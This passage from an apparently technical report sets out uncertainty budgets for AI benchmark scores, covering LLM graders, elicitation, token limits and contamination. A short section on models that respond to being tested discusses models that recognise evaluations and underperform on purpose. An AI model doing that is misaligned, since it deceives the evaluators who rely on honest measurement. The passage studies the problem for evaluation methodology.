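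PPI++, the best of the methods, averages expert labels on a random sample of each model's own answers. It then adjusts that average by a fraction of the difference between the grader's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. The fraction shrinks towards zero if the grader is poor, so that the estimate relies on the expert labels, while a good grader's extra marks narrow the interval. In the example with 200 labels out of 500 answers, the uncertainty would fall from 2.3 to about 2.0 points. In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the lead right, but its interval still excluded the lead's true size.

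Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero before sharing a correction between models. In biology, the check clearly indicated a difference. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction produced a false lead for Qwen. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a shared correction is safe when two models are nearly tied.

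The unusual task in this experiment probably raised the graders' error rates. The graders saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct option. If a model reasoned carelessly but answered correctly, a grader that rejected the reasoning could be marked wrong. A grader that compares a final answer with a key should do better, but an evaluator still has to show that the grader is equally accurate on each model.

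### Why more questions cannot fix a single grader

For open-ended tasks such as writing advice or explaining an idea, LLM graders often score answers on a scale. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how precisely such scores can distinguish AI systems. The study, a single-author preprint whose data are available only on request, covers 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine LLM graders scored the answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand chose because systems differed strongly on it.

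When the same graders mark two systems on the same items, any general leniency cancels in the comparison. The error variance that remains in each system's score is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_j n_r}\right)$$

for $n_i$ items, $n_j$ graders and $n_r$ repeats of each judgment. The first term is the system-by-judge term, which exists because some graders favour some systems. Inside the brackets, $\sigma_{si}^2$ exists because some systems do better on some items, $\sigma_{sij}^2$ covers combinations of system, item and grader, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the randomness of a single judgment.

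The system-by-judge term does not depend on the number of items, so adding items does not reduce it. If a judge scores one system 0.3 points too high relative to the others because it prefers that system's style, the error will still be 0.3 points after a thousand items. Only adding judges with different preferences can reduce this error.

Gringras used the generalizability coefficient to describe how far differences between models would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks. Anand uses it for other graders and items. With one grader and unlimited items, it cannot rise above

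$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of true differences between systems. The height of this ceiling depends on which graders an evaluator might have picked. Three of Anand's nine were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a copy of another grader served by a different route. Without them, the ceilings are much higher:

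| Questions | Ceiling, all nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The conventional threshold for adequate reliability is 0.8. None of the four sets reaches it with all nine graders, but three do with the six current ones. Anand concludes that a single current grader cannot reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, no matter how many items it grades. However, the 95% interval for the highest reliability such a grader could reach is 0.68 to 0.87, which includes 0.8, so the data do not establish this conclusion. The algebra applies to any set of graders, but the numbers describe models from two companies, and the Arena-Hard figures are based on only 17 items.

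The scoring instructions mattered about as much as the choice of graders. Anand had used one general rubric throughout. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers for some questions, raised the ceiling on that benchmark from 0.623 to 0.798 for the same eight graders. With 30 items, the number of graders needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

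With one grader using the general rubric on all 80 MT-Bench questions, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.54 points on the 0-to-5 scale. In a wider audit of papers, Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than that, with a median of 0.17 points.

Estimating these variances also requires checking that each repeated judgment is new. The service through which Anand accessed the graders had stored their earlier responses, so 99.8% of the repeats were at first identical, character for character, and the random part of the variance, $\sigma_e^2$, appeared to be zero. Anand noticed only because the response identifiers in the log matched, and someone without such a log would have concluded that LLM graders are perfectly consistent.

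### Asking which of two answers is better

Anand also had four graders compare each system's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer and pick the better one. The system-by-judge term almost disappeared, and the single-grader ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The graders agreed much more on which answer was better than on what score each answer deserved. This part of the study covered only 11 systems and 19 items after Anand removed incomplete data.

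Pairwise comparison introduces a bias from the order in which answers appear. One system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The simplest correction is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. Always presenting this system first would overstate its win rate by 4.3 points relative to that average.

Subtracting a constant 4.3 points would be a poor substitute because the effect varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. If all of that variation is real, always presenting each of two systems first would leave a standard uncertainty of about 5 points in the difference between their win rates. Some of the variation is probably noise, because there were so few items per system.

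### Rotating the graders

Adding graders normally multiplies the cost of an evaluation. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rotating through a panel of graders, so that each answer needs only one judgment. The first grader marks one answer, the second marks the next, and so on, until every grader has marked an equal share.

In one study, five models answered the MT-Bench questions and also served as graders. With one answer per question and one grader, differences between graders accounted for more than 94% of the variance in each model's score. For GPT-5.2, these differences produced a standard deviation of 0.58 points on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 0.13 from all other sources. Some of this variation comes from how lenient each grader is overall, which cancels when one grader marks every model, but enough remains to change the ranking. Qwen 2.5 7B tied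 for first place under its own grading but came last under the panel's.

Zhu and colleagues then gave each method five judgments per question and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

| Method | Wrong top model |
|---|---|
| One grader marks five answers | 51% |
| A random grader for each of five answers | 33% |
| All five graders mark one answer | 27% |
| Rotation over five answers | 20% |

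Rotation does better than having all five graders mark the same answer because it also averages over five different outputs from the model.

How much grader uncertainty remains depends on the measurand, as it did for prompts. If the measurand is the average score that these five graders would give, rotation removes their average differences completely. If it is the score that competent LLM graders in general would give, the five are only a sample, and GPT-5.2's score still has a standard uncertainty of about 0.3 points from the choice of panel. In both cases, any preference that all five share stays in the score. A grader's leniency can also vary between benchmarks, so an evaluator cannot measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support.

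### What human labels rest on

Rotation brings the score closer to the panel's average, but checking whether that average is correct requires a comparison with something outside the panel. Evaluators usually use human experts' labels as the reference standard. Expert review can also miss errors. Every task in SWE-bench Verified had passed review by three experts, but the later audit still found at least 82 faulty tasks.

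Errors in the experts' labels bias the correction. Suppose the grader in the worked example has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and the experts mislabel 5% of the cases at random. The grader then disagrees with the labels about 10% of the time, and its measured sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.90. The evaluator corrects 20% to 12.5%, when the right answer is 16.7%. This error is as large as the standard uncertainty in the budget, and more labels of the same quality would not reduce it. If the experts and the grader tend to make the same mistakes, the grader looks better than it is, and the bias is in the opposite direction.

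Experts who disagree about a mathematics problem or a software fault can keep checking until they find out who is wrong, but there may be no right answer to find when they disagree about the quality of a summary. Anand reanalysed SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated by three experts and five crowd workers. The ratio of system-by-rater variance to true variance between systems was 0.34 for experts, 0.67 for crowd workers and 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM graders. The LLM graders therefore agreed with one another more than the experts did.

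The LLM graders agreed with one another more closely than they predicted the experts' verdict. Going from one grader and 10 items to nine graders and 50 items raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and had levelled off by the end. One possible reason is that the graders share preferences. On the public benchmarks, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Anand warns that SummEval is a single, dated task that may make LLM graders look better than they are, and the comparison covers only one aspect of quality.

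When further checking cannot settle a disagreement, the evaluator has to define the measurand by a procedure, such as averaging the ratings of experts with stated qualifications who use a stated rubric. The experts who took part are then a sample of those who qualify, so their disagreement belongs in the uncertainty budget. With three experts and SummEval's ratio of 0.34, the choice of experts alone gives each system's score a standard uncertainty of $\sqrt{0.34/3}$ = 0.34 times the standard deviation between systems. Scores from an LLM grader corrected against those three experts' ratings also have that uncertainty, however many summaries it grades.

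## Can under-elicitation and contamination be given an uncertainty?

A grader may be too lenient or too strict, and expert labels reveal which. With two other errors, evaluators know the direction in advance but not the size: weak elicitation lowers a score, and contamination (training on the test items) raises it. (Neither is an error if the measurand is only the outcome of a fixed procedure on fixed items.)

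Under the GUM, the evaluator should correct such an error and enter only the correction's uncertainty in the uncertainty budget. This is possible only if someone has measured the error's effect on the score. Suppose earlier tests found that a tight limit on tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, lowers a model's score by 8 points, with an uncertainty of 1 point. The evaluator then adds 8 points to the score and enters 1 point in the budget.

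### Searching for a better score

Researchers try to measure under-elicitation with elicitation experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes its method in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers first establish a baseline and run a pilot. They then try other prompts, add tools, change the scaffold, pick the best of several answers or have copies of the model criticise each other. They also report the attempts that did not help, so colleagues do not repeat them.

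Such a search can introduce the opposite error. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 items, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be 3.7 points too high on average. *Best Practice*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), describes tuning on the items used for the reported score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

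The split increases the uncertainty of the final score. If an evaluator keeps 50 of 198 items for the final score and the model gets 80% of them right, the standard uncertainty for generalized accuracy is 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the full set. The International Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a large benchmark can keep a much larger share for the final score.

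Fine-tuning goes further than prompting. The evaluator trains the model on worked examples from the tuning set and then tests it on unseen items. This requires access to the model's weights or a training service, which many outside evaluators lack.

### Larger token budgets

The best recent measurements concern how long a model may work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task. The software summarised earlier work when the record grew long, and the model could submit new answers until it began repeating itself. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. The average gains over the usual published limit, in percentage points, were:

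| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

An evaluator could use this table to correct a score in the way the GUM intends. Suppose a new model solves 40% of FrontierMath with 1 million tokens. If the 11.0 is treated as the standard deviation between models, the estimate for 10 million tokens is 51.7%, with a standard uncertainty of about 11 points from the correction. This result is valid but of little use, because the uncertainty is almost as large as the 11.7-point correction itself. The FrontierMath figures are also based on only 12 problems.

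Running the new model itself with the larger limit on a random subset of items would give a much better correction, and is often affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

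This error does not cancel when two models are compared, as aballance's constant offset would, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks (the length of task it completes 80% of the time) from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the horizon at the current frontier from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May.

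### What a plateau means

If the score is still rising when the model reaches the token limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which they judge from the last doubling. The score must therefore gain less than 0.3 points between half the limit and the full limit. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, the curve counts as rising if two attempts first succeed in the second half of the limit. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, one is enough, so a flat curve there means that none of a model's 60 attempts first succeeded in the second half.

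By this criterion, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, while on HealthBench all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000. But the HealthBench plateau depended on how the tokens were used. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the share solved rose from 50% to 78%. Part of that gain depends on someone being able to pick out the good answer, so a user may not get the full gain.

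The procedure can also cause a plateau. When the model received no feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer and the software stopped it. A different scaffold might have led the model to try something else. A plateau therefore supports only the narrow claim that more tokens would add little under this procedure.

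The curves are also biased in the other direction, because they credit a model with its best answer so far and so can never fall. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scoring the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from more tokens was 15.5 points when the model learned whether it was right and 8.3 when it did not. An evaluator who corrects a score by 15.5 points assumes that the user can also check answers.

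### How much elicitation is enough?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. "What the model can do" is therefore an incompletely defined measurand, and no experiment can remove its definitional uncertainty. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that doesn't specify the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

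The evaluator can narrow the definition by specifying a level of effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the effort that a motivated bad actor would plausibly make, and AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their skill, knowledge and computing resources. The International Network asks for elicitation to a level relevant to the purpose of the test, which need not be the maximum. Under a definition like "performance after two weeks' work by a skilled team with $10,000 of computing", the hidden ability has a definite size, although an evaluator who has done less work than that still has to guess it.

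### Putting a number on hidden ability

Suppose a model scores 60% and experts judge that better elicitation would add between 0 and 10 points, with no value in that range more likely than another. The Type B rule for a flat distribution applies. For a range from 0 to $B$,

$$\text{correction} = \frac{B}{2} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{B}{\sqrt{12}}$$

| Assumed range | Correction | Standard uncertainty | Corrected score |
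|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 points | 5 | 2.9 | 65% |
| 0 to 20 points | 10 | 5.8 | 70% |
| 0 to 40 points | 20 | 11.5 | 80% |

The assumed bound determines both the correction and its uncertainty, and the test data affect neither. The only bound that needs no judgement is 40 points, because no score can exceed 100%. The shape of the distribution also matters, but less. If the probability density of the gain falls linearly from its peak at 0 points to zero at 10, the correction is 3.3 points and the standard uncertainty is 2.4 points.

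Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, advises in a leaflet correcting an error only if the correction's uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty from leaving the error in. If the error is equally likely to take any value from zero to $B$, its typical size when uncorrected is $B/\sqrt{3}$, exactly twice the uncertainty of the correction. The correction therefore passes this check for every value of $B$, including absurd ones, so the check does not help here.

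Even so, there is a case for stating the expert range, which the GUM allows. An evaluator who omits it in effect assumes that the hidden ability is zero, which is also a judgement and usually a worse one. If the range is stated, a critic who thinks 20 points more realistic can redo the calculation. Measurements can also inform the range. For example, the table of token gains is a reason to assume a wider range for a FrontierMath score obtained with 1 million tokens than for a SWE-bench Pro score obtained with 16 million.

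The case against including hidden ability in the uncertainty budget is that a guess then looks like a measurement. A reader who sees "65% with a standard uncertainty of 2.9 points" can't tell that the 5-point shift came from a discussion among experts. Past gains are also a weak guide to what undiscovered techniques would add, because they come from techniques people have already found. The alternative is to leave hidden ability out of the budget and add a one-sided statement: "The model solved 60% of the items, with a standard uncertainty of 3.5 points for the choice of items. It had 10 million tokens per task and the best of 20 prompts. Better elicitation could raise the score, which was still rising at the token limit."

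Metrology offers some support for both. When the cause of a bias isn't fully understood, a NIST handbook recommends reporting the value as measured and adjusting the uncertainty. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) proposes extending the GUM to cases where correction is impractical, but its method is for a bias of known size, and the size of hidden ability is unknown. Eurachem lists reporting an uncorrected bias separately as one option.

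It seems best to treat measured and unmeasured error separately. If the evaluator has run the model with stronger elicitation on a subset of items, the measured gain is an ordinary correction and its uncertainty belongs in the budget. Any error beyond the strongest elicitation tried belongs in the one-sided statement, along with a record of what the evaluator tried. Without that record, readers cannot tell whether a lower bound reflects a month of work or an afternoon. Experts can still offer a range for the unmeasured error, provided that it stays separate from the measured uncertainty.

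### Models that respond to the test

All of this assumes that the model's behaviour does not depend on whether it is being tested. Measurement sometimes changes physical objects too. A cold thermometer cools a small cup of water, but by a known law, so a technician can correct for it. No comparable law exists for a model that recognises a test and behaves differently, or that underperforms on purpose. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when a prompt tells them to, but this does not show how often they would do so unprompted.

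Repeated runs do not reveal the error, because the model may behave the same way every time. A plateau could be the level at which the model limits its performance. Stronger elicitation is a partial safeguard because fine-tuning, for instance, may bring out an ability that prompting did not. The evaluator can also remove signs of a test from the items and see whether the score changes, but this tests only the signs someone thought of.

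The International Network asks evaluators to report any case in which a model's output mentions being tested. It adds that the absence of such a mention does not rule out awareness, and that measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem. Even the direction of the error is uncertain, since awareness could raise or lower the model's performance. Experts would have almost no evidence on which to base a range, so the evaluator should state any assumption about awareness in words and report any evidence against it.

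### Estimating contamination

Contamination is easier to measure, because an evaluator can write questions that the model has not seen. The evaluator can compare scores on a public benchmark with scores on a private set of the same kind. Suppose a model scores 80% on 198 public items and 74% on 198 private ones. The gap is 6 points with a standard uncertainty of 4.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The other method is to rewrite the public items, changing names, numbers or wording but not the skill required, and pair each rewritten item with its original. If success on the two versions is as strongly correlated as in the earlier paired example, the uncertainty of the gap falls to about 2.3 points.

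Neither gap measures contamination alone. The new items may be harder, which makes the gap too large. A model trained before the public benchmark appeared can serve as a control, because any gap in its scores must come from difficulty or chance. If rewritten items are too close to the originals, the model still benefits from what it memorised and the gap is too small.

Once a good private set exists, it is sensible to report the private score instead of a corrected public one. Subtracting the 6-point correction from the model's public score of 80% just gives its private score, 74%. The evaluator cannot safely apply the same correction to another model, because its training data were different. However, private questions can leak whenever an evaluator sends them to a company's server, and outsiders cannot check the answer key for errors like those in FrontierMath.

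In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (March 2026) looked for contamination without writing new questions. In one condition, a copy of a model received a multiple-choice question and passed it on as completely as possible to a second copy, which answered without seeing the original. In the other, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy saw only these garbled versions. Song and colleagues reasoned that garbling should not help a model that has never seen the question. If the model does better with the garbled versions, the fragments may have triggered a memory of the answer.

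Researchers tested 12 models on 100 questions from a public benchmark. Five of the models did better with one garbled version of a question than with the complete question, and 10 did better with eight garbled versions. Across all models, answers that changed from wrong to right rose from 112 with one garbled version to 180 with nine, while those that changed from right to wrong fell from 150 to 116. Of the 62 gains over the complete question, 48 were smaller than 10 points.

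Memory is only one possible explanation for the gains. Nine rewordings of a question also give a model nine chances to identify what matters, and the copies that wrote them had seen the original. Many of the gains are within the noise. For example, one model's 3-point gain came from six answers that improved and three that got worse, which gives a standard uncertainty of about 3 points. The largest gain, 26 points, came from a model that scored only 16% with the complete question, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That model scored exactly 0 in three other settings, and another model scored exactly 0 in five, which suggests a technical fault. A trial on questions that no model could have seen would have helped to separate these explanations.

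Even if memorization caused the gains, they could not be used directly to correct the benchmark score. Song and colleagues define inflation as the difference between a model's expected benchmark score with and without contamination, but their experiment measures how the model responds to garbled questions. Nobody has established how many points of inflation correspond to a 10-point gain. A large gain is a good reason to test the model on private items.

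Under-elicitation and contamination can both affect the same score. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from extra tokens on public FrontierMath problems, and they note that newer models may have trained on some of those problems. If experts assume 0 to 10 points of hidden ability and, independently, 0 to 10 points of inflation, the two corrections cancel and leave the score unchanged, but their uncertainties combine to add 4.1 points.

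## How are the components combined into one budget?

The components combine by the same root-sum-of-squares rule as the three lines of the weighing budget. Most of the work is deciding what belongs on each line, to avoid counting an effect twice or omitting a large one.

### A worked budget

All the figures in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to know a model's accuracy on questions of a certain kind, with any reasonable prompt wording and any ordinary server and simple scaffold, as experts would mark it. The model answers 400 such questions once each, and an LLM grader passes 282 of the answers, or 70.5%. The measurement model is

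$$y = \bar s + c + \delta_p + \delta_s$$

where $\bar s$ is the observed pass rate, $c$ the correction for the grader's mistakes, $\delta_p$ the error from using only one wording and $\delta_s$ the error from using only one server and scaffold. The best estimate of the last two is zero, and every sensitivity coefficient is 1.

The evaluator had earlier run a pilot on 200 practice questions of the same kind. Scores across six prompt wordings had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Repeated runs with a single wording had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the wording itself contributes a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.7^2 - 1.2^2}$ = 1.2 points.

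Experts also re-marked 200 of the pilot answers. The grader had wrongly passed five and wrongly failed four, so the correction is −0.5 points and the corrected score is 70%. Because 4.5% of the marks were wrong, the correction has a standard uncertainty of $\sqrt{0.045/200}$ = 1.5 points.

The evaluator could not test other servers and scaffolds. From published comparisons, the evaluator judges that using them would change the score by at most 2 points in either direction, and treats every value in that range as equally likely.

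| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and runs | Type A, 400 marks | 2.3 | 51% |
| Prompt wording | Type A, pilot with six wordings | 1.2 | 14% |
| Server and scaffold | Type B, limits of ±2, flat distribution | 1.2 | 13% |
| Grader correction | Type A, 200 re-marked answers | 1.5 | 22% |
| **Combined** | | **3.2** | |
| **Expanded (k = 2)** | | **6.4** | |

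The evaluator reports (70.0 ± 6.4)% and adds a one-sided statement beside the table: "The model had 64,000 tokens per question, and its score was still rising at that limit. Better elicitation could raise the score, and the ±6.4 does not include this possible increase."

The first row alone would give an error bar of ±4.6. The gap between this error bar and the full budget's grows with the number of questions, because the other three rows do not depend on that number. With 4,000 questions instead of 400, the first row alone would give ±1.4, but the full budget would give ±4.7.

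### Counting each effect once

The first row already includes run-to-run variation, because the scatter of the 400 single marks reflects both the difficulty of the questions and chance differences between runs. The evaluator therefore subtracted this variation from the spread of the pilot scores. Entering the full 1.7 points for prompt wording would have counted it twice and raised the combined uncertainty from 3.2 to 3.4. Adding a separate row for repeated runs would also count it twice.

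A pilot that changes one factor at a time cannot reveal interactions between factors. Suppose the model scores 70% with the usual wording and scaffold, 69% with a new wording and 69% with a new scaffold. If the two effects added up, changing both would give 68%. But if the new scaffold cuts off the longer answers that the new wording produces, the score might be 62%.

An interaction between prompt wording and questions can also be counted in the wrong row of the budget. A wording may, by chance, suit some of the 200 practice questions, which changes its score in the pilot. Using more questions would shrink this part of the prompt effect, but not a general shift caused by the wording. With only one run per question and wording, the evaluator cannot tell how much of the 1.2 points would shrink.

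### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, addresses both problems by varying the factors together. In the first stage, the researcher runs every combination of, say, items, wordings and judges, and splits the variance of the marks into components for each factor and each interaction. In the second, called a decision study, the researcher uses those components to predict the uncertainty of untried designs. Gringras's generalizability coefficients for scaffolds and Anand's for graders come from this theory.

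Messing applied it to language models in April 2026 under the name "total evaluation error". If a judge $j$ marks item $i$ with prompt wording $v$ at temperature $h$ on run $r$, the mark is

$$Y_{ivhj}^{(r)} = \mu + \alpha_i + \rho_v + \tau_h + \lambda_j + (\alpha\rho)_{iv} + (\alpha\tau)_{ih} + (\rho\tau)_{vh} + (\alpha\lambda)_{ij} + (\rho\lambda)_{vj} + \epsilon_{ivhj}^{(r)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the next four terms are the separate effects of the item, wording, temperature and judge. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(\alpha\lambda)_{ij}$ is large when a judge is unusually harsh on one item. The last term is the remaining variation, including random differences between runs.

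Statisticians call this a mixed model because it treats some effects as random and others as fixed. Items and wordings are random because the developers could have picked others, while temperature and judge are fixed by the researcher. If the chosen judges are lenient on average, the result shifts but its stated uncertainty doesn't grow. Messing therefore recommends reporting separately how much the result depends on such choices.

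At a fixed temperature, the projected variance of the average score for $n$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ runs is

$$u^2 = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\rho^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\rho}^2}{nV} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\lambda}^2}{nM} + \frac{\sigma_{\rho\lambda}^2}{VM} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{nVMR}$$

The interactions with temperature have the same divisors as the first two terms, so those terms include them. More items reduce four of the six terms, but not the wording term or the interaction between wordings and judges. More wordings reduce every term except the item term and the interaction between items and judges. More judges reduce the last three terms. More runs reduce only the final term, which more items, wordings or judges also reduce.

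### What the framework found on two benchmarks

The AILuminate benchmark tests whether a model responds safely to hazardous prompts. Messing, who is affiliated with MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, collected 141 usable responses from four models to 36 of the benchmark's prompts. Three LLM judges classified each response as safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 judge calls cost about $12.

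Disagreement between judges over particular responses accounted for about 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 5%. The judges agreed on most responses, and most of their disagreement came from a small group of borderline ones. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard uncertainty by 49% but require nine times as many calls. The full experiment, with 120 times as many calls, would cut it by only another 3%.

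An evaluator should not copy the 44% into another benchmark's budget, because the share from judge disagreement depends on the scale used in the analysis and on the judges. When Messing refitted the data on a logit scale, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better when nearly all of them are the same, the share rose to 87%. In a separate check, it was 60.6% with three leading commercial models as judges, 28.3% with three open-weight models and 23.8% with the original mix. Judge disagreement remained important in all of these analyses.

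The second test used 200 questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, scored with an answer key instead of judges. Differences between items were the main source of variance in a single mark, at 43.4%, while prompt wording accounted for only 0.5%. Averaging over 200 items reduces the item contribution to 0.22% of the single-mark variance, but the wording contribution stays at 0.5% if every item has the same wording. Wording then contributes more than twice as much variance to the final score as the choice of items.

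This helps to explain the main MMLU result. Messing simulated three ways of allocating the same number of calls. Two used a single wording, and their error stopped falling once they had used all 200 questions. The third used the remaining calls on other wordings, which roughly halved the error. The gain should be smaller for an evaluator with plenty of unused questions. The third method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. The other two methods' intervals contained it 91% to 93% of the time.

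### Where a GUM budget does better

A crossed experiment estimates interactions directly, avoids most double counting and predicts how much a larger evaluation would help, but it covers only the factors the researcher varied. Total evaluation error leaves out hardware, elicitation and contamination. It also handles one layer at a time, either the model under test or the judge, and Messing notes that it does not capture interactions between the two.

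The GUM allows a budget to include any source of uncertainty for which the evaluator can state a distribution, such as the ±2 points for servers and scaffolds in the worked budget. It also requires corrections for known errors, which matters because averaging across judges reduces only the errors that differ between them.

Combining model judges improved agreement with an outside criterion in one study and worsened it in another. In an audit of 50 responses about political institutions, Messing found that single combinations of judge, wording and temperature agreed with the majority of nine human coders 76.3% of the time on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. Combining the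 models' ratings made them match pupils' learning less well. The models agreed with one another more than with human experts, and the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error.

So adding more judges would not have fixed the lesson ratings. The evaluator needs to compare the ratings with an outside reference, as the worked budget does with its 200 re-marked answers, and include a row in the budget for the resulting correction.

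The two methods work well together. A crossed pilot can supply the Type A rows of the GUM budget, with the interactions kept separate. The GUM budget also includes corrections and the uncertainty from any factors the pilot did not vary.

### Monte Carlo propagation

The root-sum-of-squares rule gives the exact variance when the measurement model is a sum of independent inputs, as in the worked budget. For other models, it is an approximation that assumes the output changes in proportion to small changes in the inputs. JCGM published a supplement in 2008 with a more general method, Monte Carlo propagation. A computer draws a value for each input from that input's distribution and calculates the model's output. After many thousands of repeats, the evaluator reads the interval directly from the outputs.

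The difference matters most for grader corrections that divide by a small number. Suppose a grader passes 60% of right answers, fails 60% of wrong ones, and passes half of a model's answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives an accuracy of 0.1/0.2 = 50%. If the only uncertain input is the pass rate for right answers, with a standard uncertainty of 6 points, the GUM's rule gives the corrected accuracy a standard uncertainty of 15 points and an interval from 20% to 80%.

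A Monte Carlo calculation would apply the correction itself to each possible value. If the grader passes 72% of right answers, the corrected accuracy is 0.1/0.32 = 31%. If it passes 48%, the result is 0.1/0.08 = 125%. The interval from 31% to 125% is lopsided and includes impossible values, which clearly shows that the grader is too poor for this correction. That problem isn't visible in the interval from 20% to 80%, which looks plausible.

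According to ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), a supplement also published by JCGM, Monte Carlo propagation also works for inputs that depend on one another, provided the evaluator states their joint distribution, and it can produce the shortest interval with the required coverage. JCGM's version includes a procedure for checking an ordinary GUM calculation against the Monte Carlo result. For the worked budget, both methods give nearly the same 95% interval, about ±6.3 points, so the simple table is adequate. Monte Carlo propagation uses the same inputs as the table, so it cannot correct for a missing row.

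### A budget for the difference between two models

Now suppose the evaluator tests a second model in the same way, and its budget has the same four figures. If all the errors were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard uncertainty of $3.2\sqrt{2}$ = 4.5 points. But some errors affect both models alike and partly cancel. If a row has standard uncertainty $u$ for each model and the errors have correlation $r$, its contribution to the difference is $u\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With invented correlations, the budget becomes:

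| Source | Each score (points) | Correlation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and runs | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Prompt wording | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Server and scaffold | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Grader correction | 1.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| **Combined** | **3.2** | | **3.4** |

The grader correction is now the largest source of uncertainty. Its errors do not cancel in the comparison, because the experts re-marked a separate sample of answers for each model. An evaluator who wants a more precise comparison should therefore pay for more re-marking before adding questions, even though the questions were the largest source of uncertainty for each individual score.

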